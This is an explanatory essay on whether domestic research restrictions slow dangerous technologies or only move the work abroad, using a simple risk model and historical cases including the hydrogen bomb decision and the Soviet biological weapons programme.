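# Does restricting research at home slow a dangerous technology, or only change who leads it?

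## The claims, and how to tell them apart

A domestic restriction is a limit a country places on research within its borders. It may be a ban, a funding rule, a moratorium (a temporary halt to a defined kind of work), a containment rule for laboratories, secrecy, or a limit on how fast work proceeds. Governments adopt such restrictions when they think a technology could do great harm. A common objection is that other countries will build the technology anyway. Sometimes they will, but whether that is reason enough not to restrict research depends on how far behind those countries are, how careful they would be, and what researchers would have learned without the restriction.

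A recent American policy shows how the arguments get mixed up. On 28 July 2026 the National Institutes of Health, a US government agency that funds medical research, announced a policy on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could, for example, make a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. The policy bars federal money for such work at home and abroad, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Scientists who do these experiments hope to predict new diseases and prepare vaccines, according to The Standard's *US curbs virus research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic* (2026).

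Suppose an American virologist drops one of these experiments. One observer says the dangerous virus will be made later, or never. Another says a laboratory elsewhere will make it within the year. A third says Americans should have made it first, under good containment, because the work would have shown which vaccines to prepare. The three observers are answering different questions, although they seem to be having one argument.

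The first observer makes the *delay claim*, that a domestic restriction delays the technology worldwide. The second makes the *displacement claim*, that the restriction mainly moves the work, and the lead, to other countries. The third relies on the *first-mover argument*, that a country should develop a technology first because the developer can base safeguards on evidence and others will adopt them. All three also appear in the current dispute over whether the United States should slow its work on the most capable AI models.

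### Why one claim does not bring the others with it

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the worry about displacement by asking whether anyone would be safer if most countries outlawed a destructive form of nanotechnology but a few less scrupulous ones forged ahead. Even if the answer is no, it doesn't follow that the leading country should build the technology itself. Rivals may continue while the leader learns nothing useful, so displacement is real but the first-mover argument still fails. Or the leader may learn a great deal that nobody abroad adopts.

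A restriction can also delay a technology without displacing it, if nobody else is close to developing it or interested in doing so. To tell whether a restriction caused a delay, one needs the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without it. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, but the bans may have delayed it very little. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks they held simply because so few people wanted the technology, in which case it might not have been developed anyway.

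Displacement is a little easier to observe, at least when people change jobs. In *Innovation and Interdependence*, the political scientists O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024) scored the gene-editing rules of 39 countries and used published papers to track where more than 100,000 gene researchers worked. After CRISPR, a cheap and accurate method of editing genes, appeared in 2012, these researchers became more likely to move towards permissive countries, while researchers in an unrelated field did not. The effect was modest. They estimate that Germany, which has strict rules, lost about 31 gene-editing researchers from 2012 to 2019.

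That is roughly four people a year. A country can lose that many and keep its best laboratories, so the estimate shows that work moved but not whether the lead moved too. It also does not count displacement in which nobody moves, because a rival's own scientists continue the work.

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt expect this kind of migration under three conditions: a breakthrough has raised the rewards, national rules differ, and researchers are free to leave. The need for heavy equipment can keep researchers from moving, and so can government restrictions, such as the visa and travel controls the United States put on nuclear weapons scientists after the Second World War.

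A restriction that sends research to more permissive countries could also unintentionally slow the technology everywhere, if those countries have more accidents. In a survey experiment, the same two researchers gave some of 1,075 Americans an invented news story about gene-edited babies, set in the United States, Britain or China. The story reduced support for public funding of gene-editing research regardless of where it was set. A real death had a much larger effect. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna recalls that the field mostly went away for at least a decade.

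### The Collingridge dilemma

The idea that understanding should come before rules has a respectable source. In *The social control of technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma of control. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow", in the words Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), because firms, workers and users have come to depend on the technology and defend it.

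Half of the dilemma is a reason to learn about a technology before regulating it. People who write rules early know too little about it and may restrict the wrong work. Critics of the American pathogen policy make this complaint. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, about 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 are still on hold, and around half of them concern tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and that doctors can treat.

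The other half supports early limits. If a government waits for evidence of harm, the evidence may come too late for it to do much in response. This is a particular problem for the first-mover argument, because a country that builds a technology to learn about it also builds the factories, careers and military plans that make the lessons hard to apply. Competition makes this worse. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge counted rivalry, between nations as well as firms, among the obstacles to changing course, because competitors put their effort into perfecting one path and stop looking for others.

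Collingridge's own remedy was to make decisions that people could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong, rather than to forecast better or ban sooner. That means keeping several technical options open, preferring low fixed costs, and being wary of projects with long lead times, very large units and specialised infrastructure. Applied to research, his advice favours small steps over a crash programme, and a moratorium that expires unless renewed over a permanent ban.

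*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over some forty years of experience, argues that the dilemma is less binding than its starkest form implies. New technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. For example, regulators can limit the known pollutants a novel engine emits without understanding the engine. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers built redundant safety systems into a small number of well-run facilities or standard designs. Regulation still tends to trail the technology and catch up later, and the article acknowledges that this counts as success only where early mistakes don't cause irreversible harm, which rules out a disaster that nobody survives.

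Some dangers are clear from the start. Sandberg points out that physicists could foresee how destructive nuclear weapons would be from the difference in energy between nuclear and chemical reactions. The risk is also clear in an experiment meant to make a virus more contagious. The argument for waiting for evidence is weak when the danger is part of the definition, but stronger for a general-purpose technology, whose harms depend on what millions of people decide to do with it.

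### Four things a country can restrict

People say "ban" for measures that have quite different effects.

A restriction on *research* forbids the work itself, whoever pays for it. For example, Canada, Brazil, Australia and much of Western Europe have laws against altering human germline cells, which pass changes on to descendants.

A restriction on *funding* only withdraws the state's money. The American pathogen policy mainly restricts funding, though it also requires institutions that take federal money to monitor some of their other research. Before the policy, federal rules mostly did not cover privately funded research, apart from controls on certain listed pathogens and toxins, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The government wants to regulate private research too, but Huxiu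 reports that this would need action by Congress. Funding rules are also fairly easy to reverse. The United States stopped paying for some experiments on dangerous viruses in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with a new review procedure, as Zimmer and Anthes (2025) report in The New York Times.

A restriction on *publication* lets the work proceed but tries to keep the results from others. A 1952 law lets the American government order inventors to keep a patent secret. Sandberg judges that this system has kept technologies out of the public domain, but that fewer later inventions have built on them as a result. He also describes how, in the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out in the Soviet Union how to make surfaces that do not reflect radar. The military censors saw no value in this and let him publish, and American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

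A restriction on *use* allows both research and publication. The clearest example is an international protocol of 1995 that forbids its parties to use laser weapons designed to blind people. States have since developed lasers that dazzle, which may partly get around the protocol, but Sandberg finds little interest in blinding weapons.

Whether the delay claim holds depends on the type of restriction. A research ban slows the country that adopts it. A limit on public funding slows that country only to the extent that private money doesn't replace the lost funding. Secrecy mainly slows the countries that would have copied the research. A limit on use may slow research only by making the result less valuable.

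### A small model of arrival dates

A numerical example helps to distinguish the claims. The leader is the country closest to a capability, and the follower is a country that is behind the leader and may copy from it. Suppose the leader would reach the capability in year 10, and the follower would reach it in year 12 by copying or in year 16 alone.

If the leader stops at the outset, the technology first arrives anywhere in the world in year 16 instead of year 10, and the follower gets there first. The delay claim and the displacement claim are both true in this case, so a politician who cites the six years gained is describing the same outcome as one who cites the lost lead.

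The leader could also slow down without stopping. If it arrived in year 14, the world would gain four years and the leader would still be first. The effect of a stop also depends on when it happens. A leader that quits in year 8 leaves behind eight years of papers and trained people, so the follower may need much less time than it would have alone.

To compare the safety of the two courses, we also need to assume how risky each one is. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the chance of disaster is 4% if the leader builds the technology first and 10% if the follower does, but the follower's risk falls by one percentage point for each year of added preparation, counted as each year the technology first arrives after year 10. A six-year delay would then lower the follower's risk to 4%, making the two courses equally risky.

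In general, stopping is safer when

delay in years > (follower's risk − leader's risk) ÷ (percentage points removed per year of preparation)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is (10 − 4) ÷ 1, or six years. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at these values.

| Input changed | Delay | Risk if the leader builds | Risk if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 4% | 4% |
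| Follower alone arrives in year 13 | 3 years | 4% | 7% |
| Follower alone arrives in year 18 | 8 years | 4% | 2% |
| A year of preparation removes half a point | 6 years | 4% | 7% |
| A year of preparation removes nothing | 6 years | 4% | 10% |
| Follower's starting risk is 7% | 6 years | 4% | 1% |
| Leader's risk is 2% | 6 years | 2% | 4% |
| Leader's risk is 6% | 6 years | 6% | 4% |
| Follower copies in year 11 instead of year 12 | 6 years | 4% | 4% |

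A fairly small change in how far the follower is behind reverses the answer. Stopping looks reckless if the gap is three years and wise if it is eight. Yet it is very hard to know when the follower would get there alone. If the leader went ahead, nobody saw how long the follower would have taken without it, and if the leader stopped, nobody saw when the leader would have finished. Formal models of technology races add a further difficulty, because each side in them adjusts its speed to the other's.

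Sandberg's survey of past bans gives some guidance on that date. Bans have tended to work where a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, few people want it, and one body can decide and enforce. They have tended to fail where people can develop it cheaply and out of sight, the incentives are strong, and many parties are involved. He adds that no ban he examined was watertight.

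A domestic restriction also does far more when there are few possible followers, because of what Sandberg, Bostrom and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call the unilateralist's curse. When any one actor can bring about a result alone, a single misjudgement is enough. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of ten capable laboratories has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 65%. If one laboratory's government forbids the work, the chance falls only to 61%. With two laboratories, the same ban cuts it from 19% to 10%.

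### What the added years are for

Delay helps only if people use the extra time to reduce the risk. In the row of the table where preparation removes none of the risk, the technology arrives six years later, but nobody has used those years and the less careful builder develops it at full risk.

Bostrom (2002) proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) offered the idea as a guide for research funders and regulators. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink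 et al., 2024), renamed the idea.

Sandberg sorts protective technologies by how they work. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as carbon capture modifies a coal plant. A defensive technology leaves the dangerous one unchanged but reduces its harm. A substitute delivers the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does. For gain-of-function research, he suggests universal vaccines against the class of viruses that researchers are studying. This work has a political advantage over bans because the unilateralist's curse works in reverse. Even if nine funders wrongly turn down a good vaccine project, a tenth can still pay for it.

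In the model, protective work raises the number of points that each year of preparation removes. In these terms, defenders of the first-mover argument think a year of waiting removes very few points, because preparation without the technology itself is mostly guesswork, while people learn a great deal from a year of building it. They may be right about some technologies and wrong about others. Developing a vaccine may require the actual virus, for example, but designing laboratory containment probably doesn't.

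### The copy

The model's main omission is the risk from the follower's copy in year 12. Moving that date made no difference in the table because the sum counts only the first builder's risk. This amounts to assuming that the leader's safeguards bind everyone who copies the leader.

Suppose instead that the follower copies the technology but not the safeguards. It builds in year 12, after two more years of preparation, at a risk of 8%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.96 × 0.92), or nearly 12%, against 4% if the leader had stopped. On these numbers, going first is much worse, and secrecy, which seemed to change nothing, becomes valuable because it delays the copy. A fair comparison would also add to the 4%, because a leader that stopped might later copy the follower and create a risk of its own.

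There is reason to hope that safeguards developed in one country will spread to others. Sandberg notes that the first technology to arrive can set the standard for later ones and shape the law around them. But he also describes permissive action links, the coded locks that began to reduce the risk of misuse of American nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The government made them mandatory, but the armed forces resented them and took many years to put them properly into use. Since a safeguard can meet resistance even in the country that invented it, whether a rival will adopt it has to be checked case by case.

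Judging an actual restriction therefore requires answering four questions. Did the country restrict the research, the money, the publication or the use? What did its rivals do, and what would they have done without the restriction? What did researchers learn by going ahead, or fail to learn by holding back? Did those lessons lead to safeguards that people used, including those who copied the technology?

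## The hydrogen bomb: whether American restraint would have been matched

In October 1949 the American government's senior scientific advisers on nuclear weapons recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. The atomic bombs of 1945 released energy by splitting heavy atoms (fission). A hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones and can be a thousand times as powerful. President Harry Truman rejected the advice three months later. Because the United States went ahead, the debate is about what the Soviet Union would have done if it had held back. Much of the evidence emerged only decades later, in declassified American papers and in the archives and memoirs of Soviet scientists.

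### The advice of October 1949

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, ending a four-year American monopoly. Less than two weeks later Lewis Strauss urged an intensive effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, which insiders called "the Super". Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. The Commission sought advice from its General Advisory Committee (1949), nine scientists and engineers led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

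Eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October, and none would endorse a high-priority programme to develop the Super. But in their report they recommended other work on nuclear weapons: producing more fission material, making more atomic weapons for battlefield use and testing "boosting", in which a small amount of fusion makes a fission bomb more efficient. They thought the Super was probably feasible, and that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years.

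Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that using it would mean killing civilians on a vast scale, and that American restraint might set an example that placed some limits on total war. They also wrote that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. If they were right about the stockpile, their recommendation did not depend on the Soviet Union following the American example.

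In a separate statement, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. Their statement does not make clear whether the United States should hold back if the Soviet Union refused, but according to the main report, some members wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet reply. Fermi and Rabi also thought the United States could very probably detect another country's test, even without inspectors.

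### Truman's decision

Strauss and his allies, including the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, made the displacement claim. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, a weapons physicist and the first director of the Livermore laboratory, summarised their argument that Soviet scientists were bound to succeed eventually, so an American refusal would at best make the country a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed forces, agreed that a unilateral decision not to develop the weapon would not stop others from doing so, and they considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have it.

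The commissioners voted three to two against development. Their report to Truman, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, acknowledged that the Commission could not finally settle the question. Truman then appointed three officials to advise him, including Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why Soviet leaders would follow an American example of restraint. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reviewed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982 and concluded that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant had ever given solid reasons for hoping that Soviet leaders would do so.

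On 31 January 1950 the three officials met Truman for seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. He doesn't seem to have asked how soon the Russians could build the bomb, or what would follow if they built it a few months before the United States.

In January Truman announced only that work would continue, but in March he secretly ordered an all-out programme. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Bundy thinks the confession came too late to affect the January decision. In a 1990 article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) republished, Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews say it influenced the March order.

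The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, with a yield of 10 megatons (equivalent to 10 million tons of TNT). On 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 0.4 megatons that got part of its energy from fusion. In March 1954, the United States tested a 15-megaton design that engineers could easily adapt for delivery by aircraft. In November 1955, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of the same general type, with a yield of a few megatons.

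The Soviet Union did not test a counterpart to the American device of November 1952 until three years later. The bomb it tested in August 1953 was a large boosted fission bomb, according to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), though supporters of Truman's decision often cited the nine months between the American test and this one as proof that he had acted only just in time.

### What the Soviet Union was already doing

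Soviet scientists began studying the hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to pursue one. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested to Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic project, in September 1945 that atomic bombs might set off fusion. Reports from spies that year prompted a small study under the theorist Yakov Zeldovich.

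The work grew in 1948, after Fuchs supplied a more elaborate report on American ideas. In Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, the historian Gennady Gorelik explains that Soviet leaders took the report's detail as proof of an intensive American effort. They ordered a second team of theorists to help Zeldovich. Andrei Sakharov, later the main designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, joined it that June, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*.

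York notes that American work on the Super had never had a very high priority before 1949 and had produced no practical result. The United States had in effect been holding back for several years, though because of other priorities rather than as a policy. The Soviet Union sped up because its leaders mistakenly believed the Americans were not holding back. A public renunciation would have been a clearer signal, but Soviet leaders could not have verified it and were inclined to suspect the worst.

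In his memoirs, Sakharov wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, already understood the hydrogen bomb's potential and that nothing would have dissuaded them from pursuing it. He thought they would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity. *Sakharov's H-bomb* reports that he also dismissed the idea of an agreement, which Fermi and Rabi had favoured. Sakharov had helped to arm the Soviet Union but later became its most famous dissident, so he had little reason to excuse its rulers or to defend the American arms programme.

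Sakharov was 28 in 1949 and took no part in Stalin's decisions, so his view is an informed judgement of the leaders, not a record of what they said. Still, it fits what happened in 1948, and Bundy, using other Soviet sources, found no sign of hesitation either. The majority's hope that example alone would restrain Stalin looks very weak. But this doesn't show that the Soviet Union would have got a hydrogen bomb just as soon without American competition.

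### How long a Soviet lead could have lasted

York tried to calculate what the United States would have lost by waiting, first in his 1975 article and then in his book *The Advisors* (1976). He assumed that the United States gave up the Super in 1950 but kept improving its fission bombs, while the Soviet Union ignored this restraint and tested its partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, as it actually did.

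That test would not have put the Soviet Union ahead. In November 1952 the United States also exploded a 500-kiloton fission bomb, developed as a backup for the Super. York thought it could probably have done so earlier if it had not also been preparing the more complicated hydrogen device. But the Soviet test would have set off an American crash programme. If this had taken as long as the real one, the Americans would have tested a hydrogen bomb in April 1956. York thought they might have managed it by September 1955, because they would have had three more years of theory, the results of the boosting test and much better computers.

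He then considered two possible dates for the Soviet bomb. In what he called the worst plausible world, Soviet scientists still succeeded in November 1955. In the most probable world they took longer, because without the 1952 American test they had no proof that a far more powerful design was possible.

| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
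| American all-out programme begins | Early 1950 | After August 1953 | After August 1953 |
| First American hydrogen bomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First comparable Soviet test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| Who is ahead | United States, by three years | United States, by roughly one to three years | Anything from the United States by two months to the Soviet Union by five |

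So the longest Soviet lead in York's scenarios is about five months. He added that a country typically needs several years after its first test to build a significant stock of weapons, and that the United States had greater capacity to produce them.

York was mainly addressing the fear that the United States would fall behind, but his dates also support the claim that restraint at home slows a technology. In both of his alternative histories, the first hydrogen bomb anywhere arrives between September 1955 and April 1956, roughly three years later than it really did, even though the Soviet Union does not match American restraint at all. York also saw a chance, much less than even, that the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could agree to forgo the weapon altogether.

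The weakest part of this reconstruction is York's assumption that someone would have found the idea that made the American bomb work about as quickly after 1953. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found it in 1951, while physicists were finishing calculations for another test. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, called it a stroke of genius that doesn't normally occur, but Teller believed that Bethe or Fermi could have had the same idea if they had applied themselves. If the Americans had needed an extra year, the Soviet lead in the worst case would have been 17 months instead of five.

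The Soviet date is just as uncertain, because nobody has established how Soviet scientists reached the idea in 1954. Gorelik sets out three explanations. His own is that Sakharov found it independently, in which case the Soviet Union might have succeeded in 1955 whatever the Americans did. The American weapons designer Thomas Reed suspects another spy, in which case the Soviet team could not have obtained the idea until an American had it. Goncharov, who worked in Sakharov's group, thinks the huge American test of March 1954 sent the Soviet team back to Fuchs's old report, which they might otherwise have left unused. Two of the three explanations therefore suggest that American restraint would have delayed the Soviet bomb, though no document confirms any of them.

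Fallout from American tests may also have helped Soviet scientists. York thought it could have held clues to the design, but the scientists later said they had bungled the analysis. Even so, the 1952 explosion had shown them that a much bigger bomb was possible.

### What the atomic bombs were worth meanwhile

Whether even 17 months would have been dangerous depends on the weapons the United States already had. The General Advisory Committee estimated that a bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. These figures fit a common rule of thumb, that the area grows with the two-thirds power of the energy:

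area ratio = (energy ratio)^(2/3), so that 1,000^(2/3) = 100

By this rule, the 500-kiloton fission bomb could devastate about a seventh of the area that the 10-megaton device could. Several large fission bombs, or many small ones, could therefore devastate as much area as one hydrogen bomb, if enough aircraft reached their targets. By 1955 the United States had about 3,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200. Soviet leaders seem unlikely to have risked retaliation on that scale just because they had tested a larger bomb first.

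The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is a rough comparison for a brief Soviet lead in the hydrogen bomb. The monopoly lasted four years, and espionage may have shortened it by about two, according to estimates cited by the Federation of American Scientists. In those years the West did not attack the Soviet Union or force it to retreat, and Stalin was not deterred from blockading Berlin in 1948. A Soviet government with a brief lead might have been more reckless than the American one was, but it would also have faced a large nuclear arsenal, whereas the United States faced none during its monopoly.

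Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought it failed politically. A president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered severe political damage. This seems right, and in York's own scenario the United States abandons its restraint as soon as the Soviet Union tests in 1953. A domestic restriction that ends in the first panic can still delay a technology by three years, but the politician who adopts it takes a considerable political risk. Bundy concluded that Truman had chosen correctly between the two options he was given, but objected that nobody had given Truman a third.

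### A ban that a rival could check

Fermi and Rabi had outlined the missing option. Bundy thought it was close to what people would now call a thermonuclear test ban, and he found no record that anyone had asked the two physicists to elaborate. The bomb's advocates were not interested in it, and Oppenheimer, who understood it, supported unconditional renunciation instead.

Governments can conceal research far more easily than a large explosion. Soviet physicists worked at closed sites, and Stalin would not have admitted inspectors, so the United States could not have verified a ban on research. The later Soviet biological weapons programme showed how much a government could hide. But the General Advisory Committee had stressed that nobody could be confident in a design without building and testing it, and the United States had just detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet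 territory. A test ban would therefore have blocked a step that neither side could skip or easily hide, while allowing theorists on both sides to continue their work. If one side had cheated, the other could have resumed development with its research intact.

An offer of this kind in 1950 might have delayed the American bomb very little. Teller and Ulam did not find the workable idea until 1951, and theorists could have kept looking for it while diplomats waited for an answer from Moscow.

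Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, revived the idea in 1952. He sat on a State Department disarmament panel with Oppenheimer as chairman and Bundy as secretary. The panel wanted to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test, due on 1 November, and seek a mutual ban on such tests. Its members argued that a successful test would spur Soviet scientists by showing that the weapon could work. They also thought the United States and its allies had more to lose if both sides got the hydrogen bomb, because they had more targets suited to so large a weapon. Finally, they argued that the American lead in atomic bombs made it safe to wait.

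Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, replied that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up in the laboratory and then break it. He also doubted that the United States would always be able to detect Soviet tests from outside the country. Acheson turned the proposal down, and Truman never saw it. Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, suggested destroying the papers about the proposal.

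The committee had wanted to test boosted bombs, which also use fusion, and the Soviet bomb of 1953 was one. Negotiators would have had to ban boosting as well, or agree on a limit and how to measure it from a distance.

Later events support part of each side's case. The National Academies recount that in 1958 President Eisenhower's science advisers told him the United States could monitor a test ban and would be safer with one. That November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the following month, much the kind of breakout Nitze had feared. But the pause had lasted almost three years, and everyone knew at once when it ended. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, which they could monitor without inspectors.

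By then Stalin had been dead for ten years. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban in 1950, and Sakharov's testimony suggests that Stalin would have refused or cheated. But an observable ban needed much less trust than the majority's plan, and a Soviet refusal would have left the United States free to go ahead.

### Safeguards or a larger arsenal

There is little sign that being first to build the hydrogen bomb led to safeguards, although defenders of the first-mover argument would expect it to. The coded locks of the 1960s suited fission bombs just as well, so engineers did not need a hydrogen bomb to invent them. Scientists also saw the weapon's main dangers before it was built. In 1949, the General Advisory Committee warned that the bomb's power had no natural limit and that it could cause very grave contamination.

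The early tests led mostly to more and better hydrogen bombs. The United States exploded six more in the spring of 1954 alone. York came to think that American policy had pushed the arms race along substantially faster than the country's security required, as he wrote in the preface to his book (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors*, 2011).

The test ban is the best candidate for a safeguard that came out of testing. The American explosion of 1 March 1954 was much larger than its designers had predicted, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Support for a ban grew in the following years, and American documents collected by the National Security Archive show that world opinion and pressure from allies helped to shape the government's position. So people did learn something from building the weapon, but they learned it through an accident,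 and a treaty took nine more years. The treaty moved American, British and Soviet tests underground and cut the fallout, but it let all three countries keep their hydrogen bombs and build more.

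## Biological weapons: giving up a programme while a rival expanded its own

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree to do the same. About two years later, Soviet leaders secretly approved a vast expansion of their own programme.

*Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969) confined future American biological work to defence, such as immunisation and controlling the spread of disease. This ended work on weapons but still allowed scientists to study dangerous microbes. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and converted the facilities to other uses. It kept its chemical weapons for retaliation.

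### Why Nixon stopped

The American programme began during the Second World War and had only recently succeeded when it ended. The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker writes in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000) that large trials in the 1960s showed biological weapons could work against whole cities. The United States therefore stopped after learning most of what it had set out to learn.

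In public, Nixon said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Tucker thinks this was untrue of the American arsenal. In the trials, the weapons had proved fairly predictable, and none of the diseases they caused spread from person to person.

He finds it more plausible that Nixon meant his announcement to hide what the Americans had learned from the trials. American planners worried that poorer countries would see biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. If a superpower declared the weapons useless, other governments might not bother to develop them.

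The United States also had little need for biological weapons. It already had nuclear weapons that could destroy cities and deter a biological attack, whereas a country without nuclear weapons had much more to gain from a cheap substitute. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that officials also judged biological weapons not to be militarily useful. This judgment is compatible with the trials, because a weapon that takes days to make soldiers ill may not help an army much during a battle. According to Time's *Defense* (1969), the Pentagon still wanted to match Soviet capabilities, but Nixon overruled it.

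Politics probably mattered too. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and Tucker suggests that Nixon hoped to deflect the criticism while keeping the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon valued more than biological weapons.

### A treaty without inspections

Britain had already given up its own biological weapons and proposed a treaty to ban them. When Nixon endorsed the proposal, only Canada had backed it. In a written statement the same day, he said the United States would seek "necessary safeguards" in the treaty's text (*Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969).

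The Soviet Union opposed the British proposal at first but changed its position in 1971. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the two superpowers then negotiated the final wording and removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons, but does not give anyone the right to visit a suspicious laboratory.

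American officials mainly wanted a treaty that many countries would sign, according to a paper by Secretary of State William Rogers attached to Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The government had decided it didn't need biological weapons whatever other countries did, so a weak treaty probably looked like a small risk. But because it had already given the weapons up, it had less to offer in exchange for inspections.

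Other countries can detect a hydrogen bomb test from a distance, but not work on biological weapons, much of which looks like ordinary medical research from outside. The Convention therefore depended on trust in the area where the superpowers trusted each other least.

### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet programme began in 1928, so Nixon's decision did not create it. By the late 1960s it was making little progress, and one of its scientists later recalled that military commanders had considered closing it. At the end of 1971, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved an expansion that made it the largest biological weapons programme any country has had. Leitenberg reports that the enlarged programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under civilian cover. It employed tens of thousands of people at its peak, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for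 germ warfare* (2012).

Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent more than a decade on the standard history of the programme, published in 2012. In his later paper, Zilinskas traces the expansion largely to scientists who wanted money for biology. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the established science of heredity. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted to catch up with new Western techniques of genetic engineering. He reportedly said that nobody would fund medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

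The quotation may not be authentic, but nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate. He had an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made it pointless. Soviet commanders also believed the United States was ahead in several important military technologies, and they feared war with China.

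This account of their motives is a reconstruction, because the documents from the time remain secret and the scientists who later talked were not cleared to know how the leadership reached its decision. The 2012 history leaves open why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons and whom it meant to attack.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Other governments learned the full scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991 American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government on as many as 15 occasions to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders were meanwhile debating the cover-up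 among themselves.

In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and had broken the Convention. That September Russia agreed to let American and British officials visit its military laboratories, but talks on arranging the visits ended in 1996 without result. Vladimir Putin's government withdrew the admission. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, when Leitenberg told Congress that nobody abroad could know whether the work had stopped.

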